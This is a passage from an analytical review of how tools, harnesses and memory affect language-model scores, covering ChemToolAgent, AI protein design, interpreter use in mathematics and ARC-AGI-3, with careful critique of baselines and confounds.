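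This study is one of the few that measured both a model alone and a tool alone. It did not measure the two together, so it does not show whether GPT-4 with an optimizer would have done better than GPT-4 by itself.

### ChemToolAgent on specialised tasks

The ChemCrow paper demonstrated its agent on 14 tasks, and the Coscientist paper on six. *ChemToolAgent* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar agent on more than a thousand questions. The first version of that paper was titled *Tooling or Not Tooling?* and called the agent ChemAgent, which is now the name of another group's system.

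ChemToolAgent also follows the ReAct cycle. It has 29 tools, of which 16 are new and several are repaired versions of ChemCrow's. The researchers tested it with GPT-4o and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two kinds of question, and compared each version with the same model reasoning in text alone.

The first kind came from SMolInstruct, a set of 14 specialised tasks such as converting between notations or predicting the product of a reaction. The table shows percentage accuracy on 50 examples per task. The last column gives a tool-alone baseline, which is the score of a specialised program that is not a language model.

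| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Specialised program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a molecule from its SMILES | 0 | 70 | 54 |
| Predict the product of a reaction | 12 | 78 | 78 |
| Predict the ingredients for a product | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| Predict side effects | 44 | 70 | 70 |
| Predict toxicity in clinical trials | 36 | 82 | 90 |
| Find a molecule from a description | 10 | 28 | 32 |

The uplift is 66 and 42 points on the two reaction tasks, as large as any in this field. But the specialised programs score the same on those tasks without GPT-4o, so the model added nothing to the accuracy of the predictions. It chose the right tool for the question and passed it the molecule. The agent clearly beat the program only on naming, probably because its naming tool searches databases first and uses a neural network only when that fails.

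The choice of model hardly mattered for these reaction tasks once the models had tools. Without tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted 22% of reaction products correctly and GPT-4o predicted 12%. With tools, they scored 80% and 78%, a difference of one example in 50. When a tool does nearly all of a task, any model that can call it correctly will get about the same score.

### ChemToolAgent on exam questions

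The second kind of question came from chemistry exams: 70 high-school and college questions from the benchmark MMLU, 223 college calculation problems from SciBench, and 93 graduate-level questions from GPQA. The scores are percent accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Test | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude 3.5 alone | Claude 3.5 with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
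| SciBench | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| GPQA | 40.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 45.9 |

Tools lowered the score in five of the six comparisons. The exception was Claude on SciBench, where it often used Python for calculations. ChemCrow did even worse, scoring only 43.3% on the MMLU questions with GPT-4o. Some of its tools no longer worked by then, so part of that loss was due to poor software maintenance.

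A chemist and two doctoral students reviewed every mistake the GPT-4o agent made on SMolInstruct and MMLU. On SMolInstruct's specialised tasks, over 99% of the 102 errors came from the tools, mostly from wrong predictions by the neural networks inside them. On MMLU's exam questions, over 90% of the 64 errors came from the model's own reasoning.

Exact arithmetic doesn't prevent an agent from misreading a question or drawing the wrong conclusion from correct numbers. One question asks what remains after one gram of rubidium reacts with one gram of bromine. The agent used Python to correctly calculate that there were 0.0117 moles of rubidium and 0.0063 of bromine. Two rubidium atoms react with each bromine molecule, so the rubidium needs only 0.0059 moles of bromine and some bromine is left over. The agent wrote down both of these numbers but concluded that the bromine would run out first.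 In another question, the agent overlooked that the measurement was of carbon, not hydrogen, so Python correctly multiplied the wrong quantities.

In a third case, the error came from the tool. The agent searched the web to find which of four elements has the lowest electron affinity, and the search service's summary gave silicon instead of calcium. GPT-4o had already written down a periodic trend that cast doubt on this answer, but it used the answer anyway.

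Yu and colleagues suggest that choosing tools and reading their output distracts the model from the question, and that wrong or conflicting output confuses it, but they tested neither explanation. The agent's prompt and step-by-step format also differed from those of the models working alone, and these differences may have caused some of the loss. Running the agent with the same prompt and format but no tools would have shown how much.

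Another of their experiments suggests that the harness matters a lot. When they put five worked examples in the prompt, Claude with tools rose from 70.0% to 82.9% on the MMLU questions, while Claude alone rose from 76.7% to 78.6%. Tools therefore lowered Claude's score by 6.7 points without the examples but raised it by 4.3 points with them. GPT-4o still did worse with tools, but the examples shrank its loss from 9.5 points to 3.3. There were only 70 questions, so Claude's 4.3-point gain from tools amounts to three questions and could be chance, but the 12.9-point rise is less likely to be.

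The choice of MMLU questions also makes the differences look larger. To save money, the researchers dropped every question that all the models got right in a preliminary run. If those questions had made up half of the original set, GPT-4o's loss of 9.5 points would have been less than five points on the full set.

These results are consistent with those for ChemCrow, because its 14 tasks resembled the specialised tasks in the later study, where tools still helped a great deal. The models of 2024 already knew most of what they needed for exams, and Yu and colleagues found that their agent could not simply fall back on that knowledge when its tools didn't help. One of the agent's 29 tools passed a question to the same model with no other tools, yet the agent still scored lower than the model alone.

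### Code in place of specialised software

A model that programs well enough can sometimes write a specialised tool instead of calling one. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5 received a short prompt and raw files from two laboratory instruments, but none of the instrument makers' software. Chemists use one instrument to confirm a molecule's structure and the other mainly to measure purity.

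The second file was in an undocumented format. Claude worked out how it encoded the data and checked its decoding by reproducing the instrument's totals for all 2,664 scans. It then calculated a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. With the other file, Claude wrongly reported that four peaks had vanished after a follow-up measurement, when only two had, but it caught the mistake in its own check.

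The two analyses took 23 and 19 minutes. Anthropic says a chemist typically needs 30 to 60 minutes per sample, although this laboratory's records show only about two minutes of hands-on work for each file of the first type. The test covered a single routine sample, so it can't establish a success rate. A score without tools would mean little here, because a model can't open a binary file without code.

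### Claude and specialised protein software

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, and a new protein designed to do this is called a binder. To design one, a researcher usually picks a spot on the target protein, generates a shape that would fit there, finds a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape, and predicts how the result would sit against the target. Specialised neural networks now do each of these steps except the first. A laboratory then makes and tests the most promising designs, and the share that bind is called the hit rate.

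When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it said its own protein-design experts had used the model to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, the company also said that Mythos 5, working alone, matched or beat skilled people at choosing binding sites, running design tools and recovering from failures. The tenfold speedup came from experts adding the model to software they already used, so it partly reflects their skill.

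The laboratory results that Anthropic published in August 2026 came from two other models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. They had internet access, the specialised design programs and a large bank of graphics processors. Claude picked the binding sites, ran the programs, improved its designs over several rounds and submitted 30 per target. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested them. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 bound, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets.

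| Model and set-up | Hit rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | 22.6 |
| Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | 26.7 |
| Mythos Preview, one target per session | 35.1 |

Anthropic compares these hit rates with a typical rate of 10–15%, which it calculated from a public database. Success ranged from 90% for the best target to none of 90 designs for a bacterial protein with a smooth surface, so an average hit rate depends heavily on which targets the testers choose. A public competition on one target, RBX1, provides a better comparison. In the competition, 3.7% of the entrants' designs bound. Mythos Preview reached 40% on the same target, and its top design bound more tightly than the winning entry.

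The two sessions with all targets are close to a controlled comparison of models, since they used the same prompt, software and limits. Each model submitted 390 designs across 13 targets, and Mythos Preview got 16 more hits than Opus 4.8, a gap that chance could easily produce. Opus 4.8 also succeeded on TNFα, a difficult target involved in inflammation, where Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic doesn't know why. The higher rate for single-target sessions may reflect better focus, but those sessions also allowed about 2.6 times as much computing per target.

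### What the prompt contributed

Anthropic wrote Claude a prompt of about 30,000 tokens before the sessions started, and gave it no scientific advice after that. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, describes the prompt as a guide to running a protein-design campaign, with advice on which tools to use, how they fail and which scores to trust. Horsman credits the result to the specialised programs and Claude's ability to coordinate them, and doesn't think Claude learned the physics of proteins.

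Claus Wilke (2026), in the newsletter *Genes, Minds, Machines*, attributes the high hit rate mainly to ESMFold2, a new structure predictor that few people were using yet. Wilke had earlier asked how Claude could outperform human protein engineers with the same tools as everyone else. Brandon Frenz, a biochemist who has designed proteins for more than a decade, then pointed out that the prompt told Claude to score its designs with ESMFold2, which Frenz considers faster and more accurate than its rivals.

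Biohub, which released ESMFold2, reports that researchers used the program to design binders against five targets, with a computer search that took days, so people can get results with it without Claude. This doesn't establish how much of Claude's hit rate came from the program, because the two projects used different targets, prompts and amounts of computing.

Two further runs would answer most of the question. The first would use a fixed script that follows the steps in Anthropic's prompt, with ESMFold2 and the same computing budget but no language model. If its hit rate were near 27%, Claude's decisions would have added little to the quality of the designs. The second would use Claude with an older scoring program. If the hit rate fell to the usual 10–15%, Wilke would be right about ESMFold2. Anthropic did neither run, but it published its prompt, designs and laboratory data, so others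 can do them.

Even if the script did as well, Claude would have saved somebody the work of writing it. Specialists can spend days or weeks running these programs for a single target, while Claude did the computational work in a day or two. That saving should be measured in hours of expert time, but the experiment didn't include experts working on the same targets. It also didn't test whether someone without training could get such results by copying the prompt, the possibility that most interests Horsman. Anthropic has blocked protein design in its general-access model Claude Fable 5 because the same skills could help someone do dangerous research.

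The tool-alone baseline also keeps rising. UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (October 2026) announced another open-source design model that surpasses its predecessors. A hit rate that looks impressive compared with last year's software may therefore be ordinary now.

### GPT-6 without specialised design programs

OpenAI tested how much a language model can do without such software. Its paper *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, 2026, reports that the company's models can design protein shapes and sequences using reasoning and ordinary code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) describes one case. To design a binder for a protein on immune cells, the model first proposed two ways the proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would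 support them.

In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binders for five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates to test. The company Onava made 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. 凤凰网 compares this with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised program for designing protein shapes. That paper used different targets, so the two rates can't be used to rank the systems.

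More than half of the hits were on one target, IL-17A. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, lists 18 hits for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. If each target had about 64 designs, the hit rate ranged from 28% for IL-17A to under 2% for TrkA, and the average without IL-17A would fall to about 7%.

A second laboratory test involved an easier task, redesigning parts of antibodies that already worked. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of small antibodies, 70% bound their target. The existing structure accounted for much of this success, so the rate isn't comparable with the 10.9% for designs from scratch.

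OpenAI's computer benchmarks come closer to separating the model from the tools, because they compare specialised programs with GPT-6 models that have only general coding tools. In one benchmark, which involves building a protein around a fixed fragment, 43.7% of an unreleased OpenAI model's designs succeeded, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. GPT-6.2, the model behind the binders, scored slightly below RFdiffusion. On predicting how small molecules fit into proteins, oaoage gives 93% for GPT-6.2 and 50% for DiffDock-L, a specialised program.

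These comparisons also have limits. Success in the first benchmark is a computer prediction that the design will fold correctly, not a laboratory result. OpenAI acknowledges that the models may have memorized some of the benchmark answers. The models also had a Python interpreter, which is a tool, so the scores are not strictly unaided. OpenAI's work shows that GPT-6 models can do parts of the design that Claude left to specialised programs, but it doesn't show that they can do all of it, since the binders depended on specialised models for their sequences and for the final selection.

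## Why the same tool helps one model and not another

On ChemToolAgent's reaction questions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got almost the same score because a specialised program did nearly all of the problem-solving. Most tools leave more of it to the model, so the gains can differ widely between models. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven models with and without a Python interpreter on 1,000 competition mathematics problems, chosen so that code would help but would not be enough to solve them. The table shows accuracy for five of the models.

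| Model | No tool (%) | Interpreter (%) | Points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | +19.3 | +0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | +0.3 | +0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | +12.5 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | −1.3 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | +4.4 | +0.21 |

o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were level without the interpreter but almost 19 points apart with it. Each model used its own developer's interpreter, so the tool wasn't the same for every model. But GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini both come from OpenAI, and GPT-4.1-mini lost a point while o4-mini gained 19.

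The most likely explanation is that the models differ in tool competence, the ability to decide when to call a tool, call it correctly and use what comes back. A weakness at any stage limits the gain. Suppose a tool could fix a certain kind of mistake, and a model succeeds at each of the three stages 90% of the time. It then fixes 73% of those mistakes. If it decides to call the tool only a quarter of the time, it fixes 20%, and perfect performance at the other two stages would raise that only to 25%.

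### Deciding to call

Whether a tool is needed depends on the model, since one model may always get a sum right that another gets wrong. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore measured need separately for each model in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. (This is a different team from the Cheng and colleagues who trained Qwen models to use Python.) They gave four small open models 4,000 arithmetic problems, ten times each, without tools. They counted a model as needing a calculator for any problem it failed at least once. They then offered the calculator and recorded when each model called it.

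| Model | Problems where it needed the calculator (%) | Called it when needed (%) | Called it when not needed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 76 | 45 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21 | 30 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41 | 26 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52 | 25 | 31 |

The weakest model needed the calculator on half the problems but called it on only a quarter of those. Qwen3-8B needed it least and called it most reliably, though it also called it on almost half the problems it could do alone. The models made the wrong choice about whether to call it on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems. On 817 factual questions with a search engine, the range was 30.8% to 41.8%. A model's habits with the calculator didn't carry over to search. Qwen3-8B, for example, searched on only 32% of the questions where it needed to.

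A wrong choice about whether to call a tool doesn't always reduce accuracy. An unnecessary call wastes time, but the answer may still be right. A model that solves a problem nine times out of ten without the tool is counted as needing it, so skipping the call is counted as wrong even though the model would usually answer correctly.

To find out where the choice goes wrong, the researchers trained two simple classifiers on the numbers a network computes as it reads a question. One predicted whether the model needed the tool, and the other predicted whether the model would call it. On arithmetic, both did fairly well for most of the models, so information about need was usually present in the network. But just before the model began its reply, the two classifiers relied on almost unrelated patterns in those numbers. In most of the wrong choices the researchers traced, the first classifier correctly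 predicted the need but the model did the opposite, which they call a gap between knowing and doing.

"Knowing" may be too strong, because longer calculations are harder and a classifier could do well on arithmetic just by detecting length. It did worse on factual questions, whose wording gives few clues to their difficulty. The signal is still useful. When the researchers used the first classifier to force or block tool calls on new arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B's wrong choices fell from 41.6% to 9.4% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 37.8% to 14.8%. Part of a model's skill with tools can therefore come from the software around it, without any change to its weights.

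### Writing the call and using the result

A model has to write calls that the tool can run, as GPT-OSS-120B's invalid calls on ARC-AGI-2 showed. Training can help. During ReTool's training, the model's programs grew nearly fivefold in length, and it began to repair its own code. In one run that Feng and colleagues reproduce, the interpreter returned an error because the program used an undefined function, and the model then wrote a version that ran.

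A model with several tools must also choose among them. *ToolLibGen* (2025) found that tools improved answers only when the tools contained knowledge useful for the question. A code interpreter alone did not always beat reasoning in text, and a disorganised collection of small tools did not reliably help on new problems, because irrelevant tools interfered.

Weaker models may need several attempts to benefit from a tool. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) used a puzzle that gets harder step by step. At step 127, a 30-billion-parameter model often needed to run its code only once, while a 4-billion-parameter model needed to revise and rerun it. A harness that allowed only one call would therefore make the tool look much more helpful for the large model than for the small one, and a higher limit would remove some of that difference.

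The same study tested whether the gain came from running code. After a model had solved step 31 with the interpreter, the researchers left the program and its output in the context but allowed no further execution. The model then got new examples for step 32 and could revise its answer up to three times. Rereading and revising helped little without the interpreter.

Even a correct result helps only if the model uses it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as research agents in eight scientific fields, on tasks such as simulating molecules and identifying unknown ions in a solution. The agent gathered evidence and then carried on without using it in 68% of the transcripts analysed. It revised a belief after a test contradicted it in only 26%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in these transcripts,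 and its labels matched human experts' labels 95.7% of the time on a sample of 25.

### Tool calls that add nothing

Early language models gained little from tools when they were shown how to use them only through a few worked examples. *Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)* (Jacovi, 2024) describes more than 340 experiments that Google researchers ran in 2023 on models such as GPT-3 and Flan-PaLM. In almost every setting, tools did not improve results on four common question-answering tests. They did not help even with rare subjects or difficult calculations, where one would expect them to help most. Some methods used ten times as many tokens as answering without tools.

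This contradicts several earlier papers, and the difference in baselines may explain why. The Google team set up a fair baseline, for example by letting the model without tools predict the tool's output. A model without tools does worse than it could if it has to use a format designed for them, which exaggerates the tools' benefit. Jacovi concluded that training models to use tools was more promising, and ReTool's results a year later support that.

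Training does not guarantee a gain. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied two open agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, whose developers had trained them to answer questions about images using code. One question was what a glove in a street-food photograph is made of. One of the agents wrote a program that loaded the photograph and displayed it again without cropping or enlarging it, and then answered. A model with no tools answered correctly on its first attempt.

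The researchers tested each agent with its tools and again with instructions not to write code. DeepEyesV2 scored 88.1% with tools and 83.3% without on a test about charts, but 37.8% with and 43.1% without on a mathematics test. Across all the problems where it called a tool, its answer changed from wrong to right in 9.3% of cases and from right to wrong in 9.4%. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%.

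Guo and colleagues also report that 93.2% of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those Thyme solved, were solvable without them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they counted a problem as solvable if either the agent without tools or a separate text-only model got it right, which gave each problem two chances to be solved without tools. The near-equal numbers of corrected and spoiled answers are stronger evidence.

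The one exception is Thyme on the mathematics and logic tests. It called a tool on only 123 of those problems, and in doing so corrected about 27 wrong answers and made about four correct ones wrong. Thyme may gain more because it calls tools selectively, although 123 problems is a small sample.

The researchers also removed parts of each tool call to see which part mattered. On the chart test, DeepEyesV2 scored 88.1% normally, 87.1% when they blanked out the result of its code, and 80.2% when they kept the result but deleted the code. Most of the benefit came from writing the program, perhaps because this made the model specify what to look for in the chart. In the step-by-step puzzle, the benefit came from running the program. This is probably because the model had the chart in its input throughout, while the puzzle required a computation that the model could not do reliably itself.

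### Better answers, weaker reasoning

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that the average accuracy of seven models rose from 37.8% to 43.3% with the interpreter, but the models' written solutions tended to get worse. The researchers call this tool-induced myopia. For example, a model asked to find the minimum of an expression may use code to try many values and report the lowest, without proving that no lower value exists.

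These measurements cover only problems with correct final answers. GPT-5 judged each model's solutions with and without the interpreter and preferred the text-only solution 52.4% of the time on average. All seven models left out more steps of the reference solution when they had the interpreter. A smaller model that grades individual steps gave six of the seven lower marks with the interpreter.

These differences are modest, and some of the measures are doubtful. The step grader gave GPT-4.1-mini 93.0% and GPT-5 57.5%, so it doesn't track the quality of reasoning across models. The gap between text-only and tool-assisted solutions also widened as the number of tool calls rose, but harder problems probably lead to more calls, so the calls may not be the cause. Firmer support comes from solutions the researchers read by hand. They picked the ten most suspicious from each model and found myopia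 in 54.3% of them.

Not every model traded reasoning for accuracy. The judge preferred the tool-assisted solutions of Claude Opus 4 (58.6%) and, very slightly, o4-mini (50.9%), the two models whose accuracy rose most. By this measure, the models that used the tool best seem to have had the smallest loss in reasoning.

Myopia matters much more to someone who needs a proof than to someone who needs a number. Adding one sentence to the prompt with an instruction to treat code results only as hints improved GPT-4.1's reasoning in the judge's view but lowered its accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%. Further training on pairs of good and bad solutions improved the reasoning more and raised accuracy slightly, to 27.6%.

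### Complements and substitutes

A tool complements ability if more capable models gain more from it. It substitutes for ability if it does something more capable models can do on their own, so the gain shrinks as models improve. This is again the interaction between model and tool, so whether a tool is a complement or a substitute can depend on the scale used to measure the gain. Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude Fable 5 contains a probable example of each.

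When Anthropic had its models play the card game Slay the Spire, letting them keep notes in files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's. Notes help only a model that records the right things and later acts on them. But Anthropic doesn't give the underlying scores, so readers can't check whether the result also holds when the gains are measured as ratios or in log-odds. The files are also a form of memory, even though the model reaches them through tool calls.

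Helper software for the video game Pokémon FireRed was a substitute for good vision and planning, which earlier Claude models lacked. Those models struggled even when the software gave them aids such as maps, navigation help and information about the state of the game. Fable 5 finished the game from screenshots alone. It might still play faster with the maps, but Anthropic did not report testing this.

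Models can also need fewer tool calls as they improve. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) reported results on 161 questions about scientific images. Every model had code execution and tools for inspecting images, and a question counted as solved only if the model answered it correctly in all three attempts. More intelligent models tended to make fewer tool calls, but the number of calls varied widely even between models with similar scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many calls per question.

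Three models took different approaches to a question that asked them to find a faint protein spot in an image of a gel and estimate the protein's weight from the scale at the side. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly in six turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the positions of the marks on the scale, enhanced the contrast and calculated a weight of about 48.7 kilodaltons. It also answered correctly, in 18 turns. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and looked at 20 images, but it seems to have measured from the printed label instead of the spot, and it got the answer wrong.

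Artificial Analysis ran no test without tools, so its results don't show whether the best models gain least from them. A capable model might gain a great deal from a few well-chosen calls. In 2025, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that reasoning models used the interpreter on far more problems than other models did, which looks like the opposite pattern. But they counted the problems on which a model made any call, while Artificial Analysis counted calls per question. A strong model could use a tool on more problems and still need fewer calls for each.

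### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games that ARC Prize released in March 2026 as the successor to the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Its results show how much a harness can change a score, and how easily one can mistake the effect of memory for that of a tool. Each game has several levels of increasing difficulty. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and must work out without instructions what the controls do and how to win (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

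The score depends on efficiency. If a typical successful human needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

(min(1.15, h/a))².

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a level the model never finishes scores zero, so the scores are not success rates. When the benchmark came out, the best general model scored 0.5%.

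Before the release, outside researchers built harnesses for it after seeing only three of the games. One team, at Duke University, let the model run Python code to search and summarise the record of its past actions. ARC Prize then tested this harness on games the team had not seen. On a variant of one game, TR87, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another, BP35, the model scored 0.0% both with and without it. The model and harness were the same in both cases, so the difference in gain came from the task. Averaging the two games would give 48.5% and hide that difference.

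Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, ran coding agents on the 25 public games. On BP35, GPT-5.4 scored between 0.07% and 24.67%, depending on its instructions and how long it reasoned, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, finished every level. The game may have leaked into the later model's training data, but the results are also consistent with the tool becoming useful only once a model can understand the game.

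The largest published gains on ARC-AGI-3 came from changes to the model's memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew past 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old moves. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

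GPT-5.6 Sol also has an official score of 7.8%, but on a separate set of 55 harder games that ARC Prize keeps semi-private. Comparing that score with 38.3% would make the gain look fivefold instead of threefold. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's record of 30.2%, which appears to be an official score, so it probably mixes the two sets as well.

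François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general settings available to every customer are fair, but a harness built for the benchmark is not. ARC Prize now publishes results both ways. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores on the semi-private games, as reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, model's own notes only (%) | Reasoning preserved, with compaction (%) |
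|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |

Preserving the model's reasoning raised its best score from 62.7% to 99.9%, but these two scores come from different effort settings. The gain was 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 points at low effort. With its reasoning preserved, the model scored almost equally well at every setting. Without it, long reasoning before each move apparently served to recover what the harness had discarded. The maximum-effort run cost about $26,000 without preserved reasoning and $17,000 with it.

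### Separating memory from code

Neither of these harnesses gave GPT-6 Astra a code interpreter, so its gain was not tool uplift. The Duke harness is harder to classify because it let the model run Python, but the model used it to look through its own past actions. The 97 points on TR87 therefore combine better memory with exact computation.

Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games, all at maximum effort, give a rough idea of the two effects.

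| Harness | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Official | 13.3 |
| Official, with preserved reasoning and compaction | 38.3 |
| Rodionov's coding agent, simplest version | 96.0 |

Memory added 25 points, and the coding agent added another 58. Those 58 can't all be credited to code, because the agent could also keep notes in files and had different instructions. It could also take up to 1,500 actions on a level, while the official rules stop a model once it has taken five times as many actions as a human, and don't let it attempt any later levels. A run with the same files, instructions and limits but no code interpreter would show how much code contributed.

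Rodionov's study does not include such a run, because every version of the agent had Python. Rodionov tested the narrower question of whether an agent does better if it must write a program that simulates the game. The idea came from an earlier agent. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that this earlier agent solved 15 of the public games with GPT-5.5 and scored 58.1%. It combined several mechanisms, which Rodionov added one at a time. The first version only had to describe the game in words. The second also had to maintain a simulator. The third got regular prompts to simplify the simulator, and the fourth had to check that it reproduced every past screen exactly.

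| Model and effort | Words only | + simulator | + simplifying | + checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a simulator raised GPT-5.4's score by four points at its higher effort setting but lowered GPT-5.5's score at both settings. Rodionov suggests that maintaining the simulator took effort away from playing. A good coding agent can write a short program when it needs one, so having to maintain a large one may only hinder it. The prompts to simplify hurt the weakest combination of model and effort setting and helped the other three. The version with checking scored best every time, but it also received ready-made templates and used up to three times as many tokens as the first version. Each agent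 played each game only once, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the full version's lead over the simplest one shrank from 6.6 points at extra high effort to 2.8 at maximum effort. The scores are close to the ceiling, but the model seems to be doing on its own what the added requirements made earlier models do. GPT-6 Astra goes further, scoring 98% or more on the harder games with preserved reasoning alone, so a code interpreter can add almost nothing to its score.

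Astra still makes heavy use of a tool when it has one. In another ARC Prize test, with a sandbox for running code, it wrote a separate set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program to find routes, then added programs for combat, for predicting the guards' movements, and for comparing its predictions with what happened.

### Whether the harness or the model matters more

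Two analyses seem to disagree about how much a harness affects performance. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on tasks such as programming, web browsing and reproducing scientific results. The leaderboard runs many of the models in two or more harnesses. The researchers found that harnesses explained more of the variation in performance than models did. In the most extreme cases, changing the harness gave the same accuracy at a hundredth of the cost.

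Ríos-García and colleagues found the reverse in their 25,000 runs of research agents. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation their statistical model explained, and the harness for 1.5%. They estimated reasoning ability from each model's answers to separate test questions in each field. The 41.4% is for this estimate, although they attribute it to the "base model" in their abstract.

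The studies' designs explain most of the disagreement. A factor can account for variation only to the extent that it varies in the sample. Suppose the models in a study differ by ±1 in log-odds and the harnesses by ±0.2. Variance depends on the square of these differences, so the models account for 25 times as much of it as the harnesses. If someone repeats the study with the same models but with harnesses that differ by ±1.5, the harnesses account for more than twice as much as the models.

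Ríos-García and colleagues compared three models of very different strength, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in only two harnesses: the ReAct cycle and one with a more structured format for tool calls. Both harnesses gave the model the same task, and they differed mainly in how the model wrote its actions. The result shows that this difference hardly matters, but it can't show the same for tools or memory, because both harnesses provided the same tools and kept the conversation history.

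The harnesses on the leaderboard differ in almost everything, including tools, prompts, memory and the number of attempts, and many were built for a single benchmark. The researchers first predicted accuracy, in log-odds, from the benchmark and the cost of the run, which explained 52% of the variation. They then added either the models or the harnesses and compared how much each improved the prediction. This comparison favors the harnesses because strong models usually cost more, so the cost term already accounts for some of the difference between models. Most harnesses also appear on only one benchmark, so a harness's estimated effect includes how well it suits that benchmark.

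Rodionov's experiment is more balanced than either, because every version of the agent ran with every model and effort setting. The model and effort setting account for about 92% of the variation among its 16 average scores, and the version of the agent accounts for 5%. But on the same benchmark, preserving GPT-6 Astra's reasoning raised its score by at least 36 points at every effort setting in the table. Rodionov's versions all had good memory and an interpreter, so they differed only in refinements. Changing the harness matters much more when it adds something the model needs than when it refines a harness that already has the essentials.

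The leaderboard also shows that a harness can help some models and hurt others, as a specialised one did on GAIA, a test of general research tasks. On a benchmark of scientific programming, however, one specialised harness made every model more accurate and cheaper to run than the leaderboard's general-purpose harness did. On most of the benchmarks, the models' rankings changed substantially between harnesses.

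A tool may help one model more than another partly because of how the models were trained. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may train its models inside it, though they can't confirm this from their data. OpenAI says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, but the official ARC-AGI-3 harness removed that reasoning. A model may gain most from tools and memory that work as they did in its training. If so, a test in an unfamiliar harness would partly measure how well the model copes with the change.

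## Do scores without tools predict scores with them?

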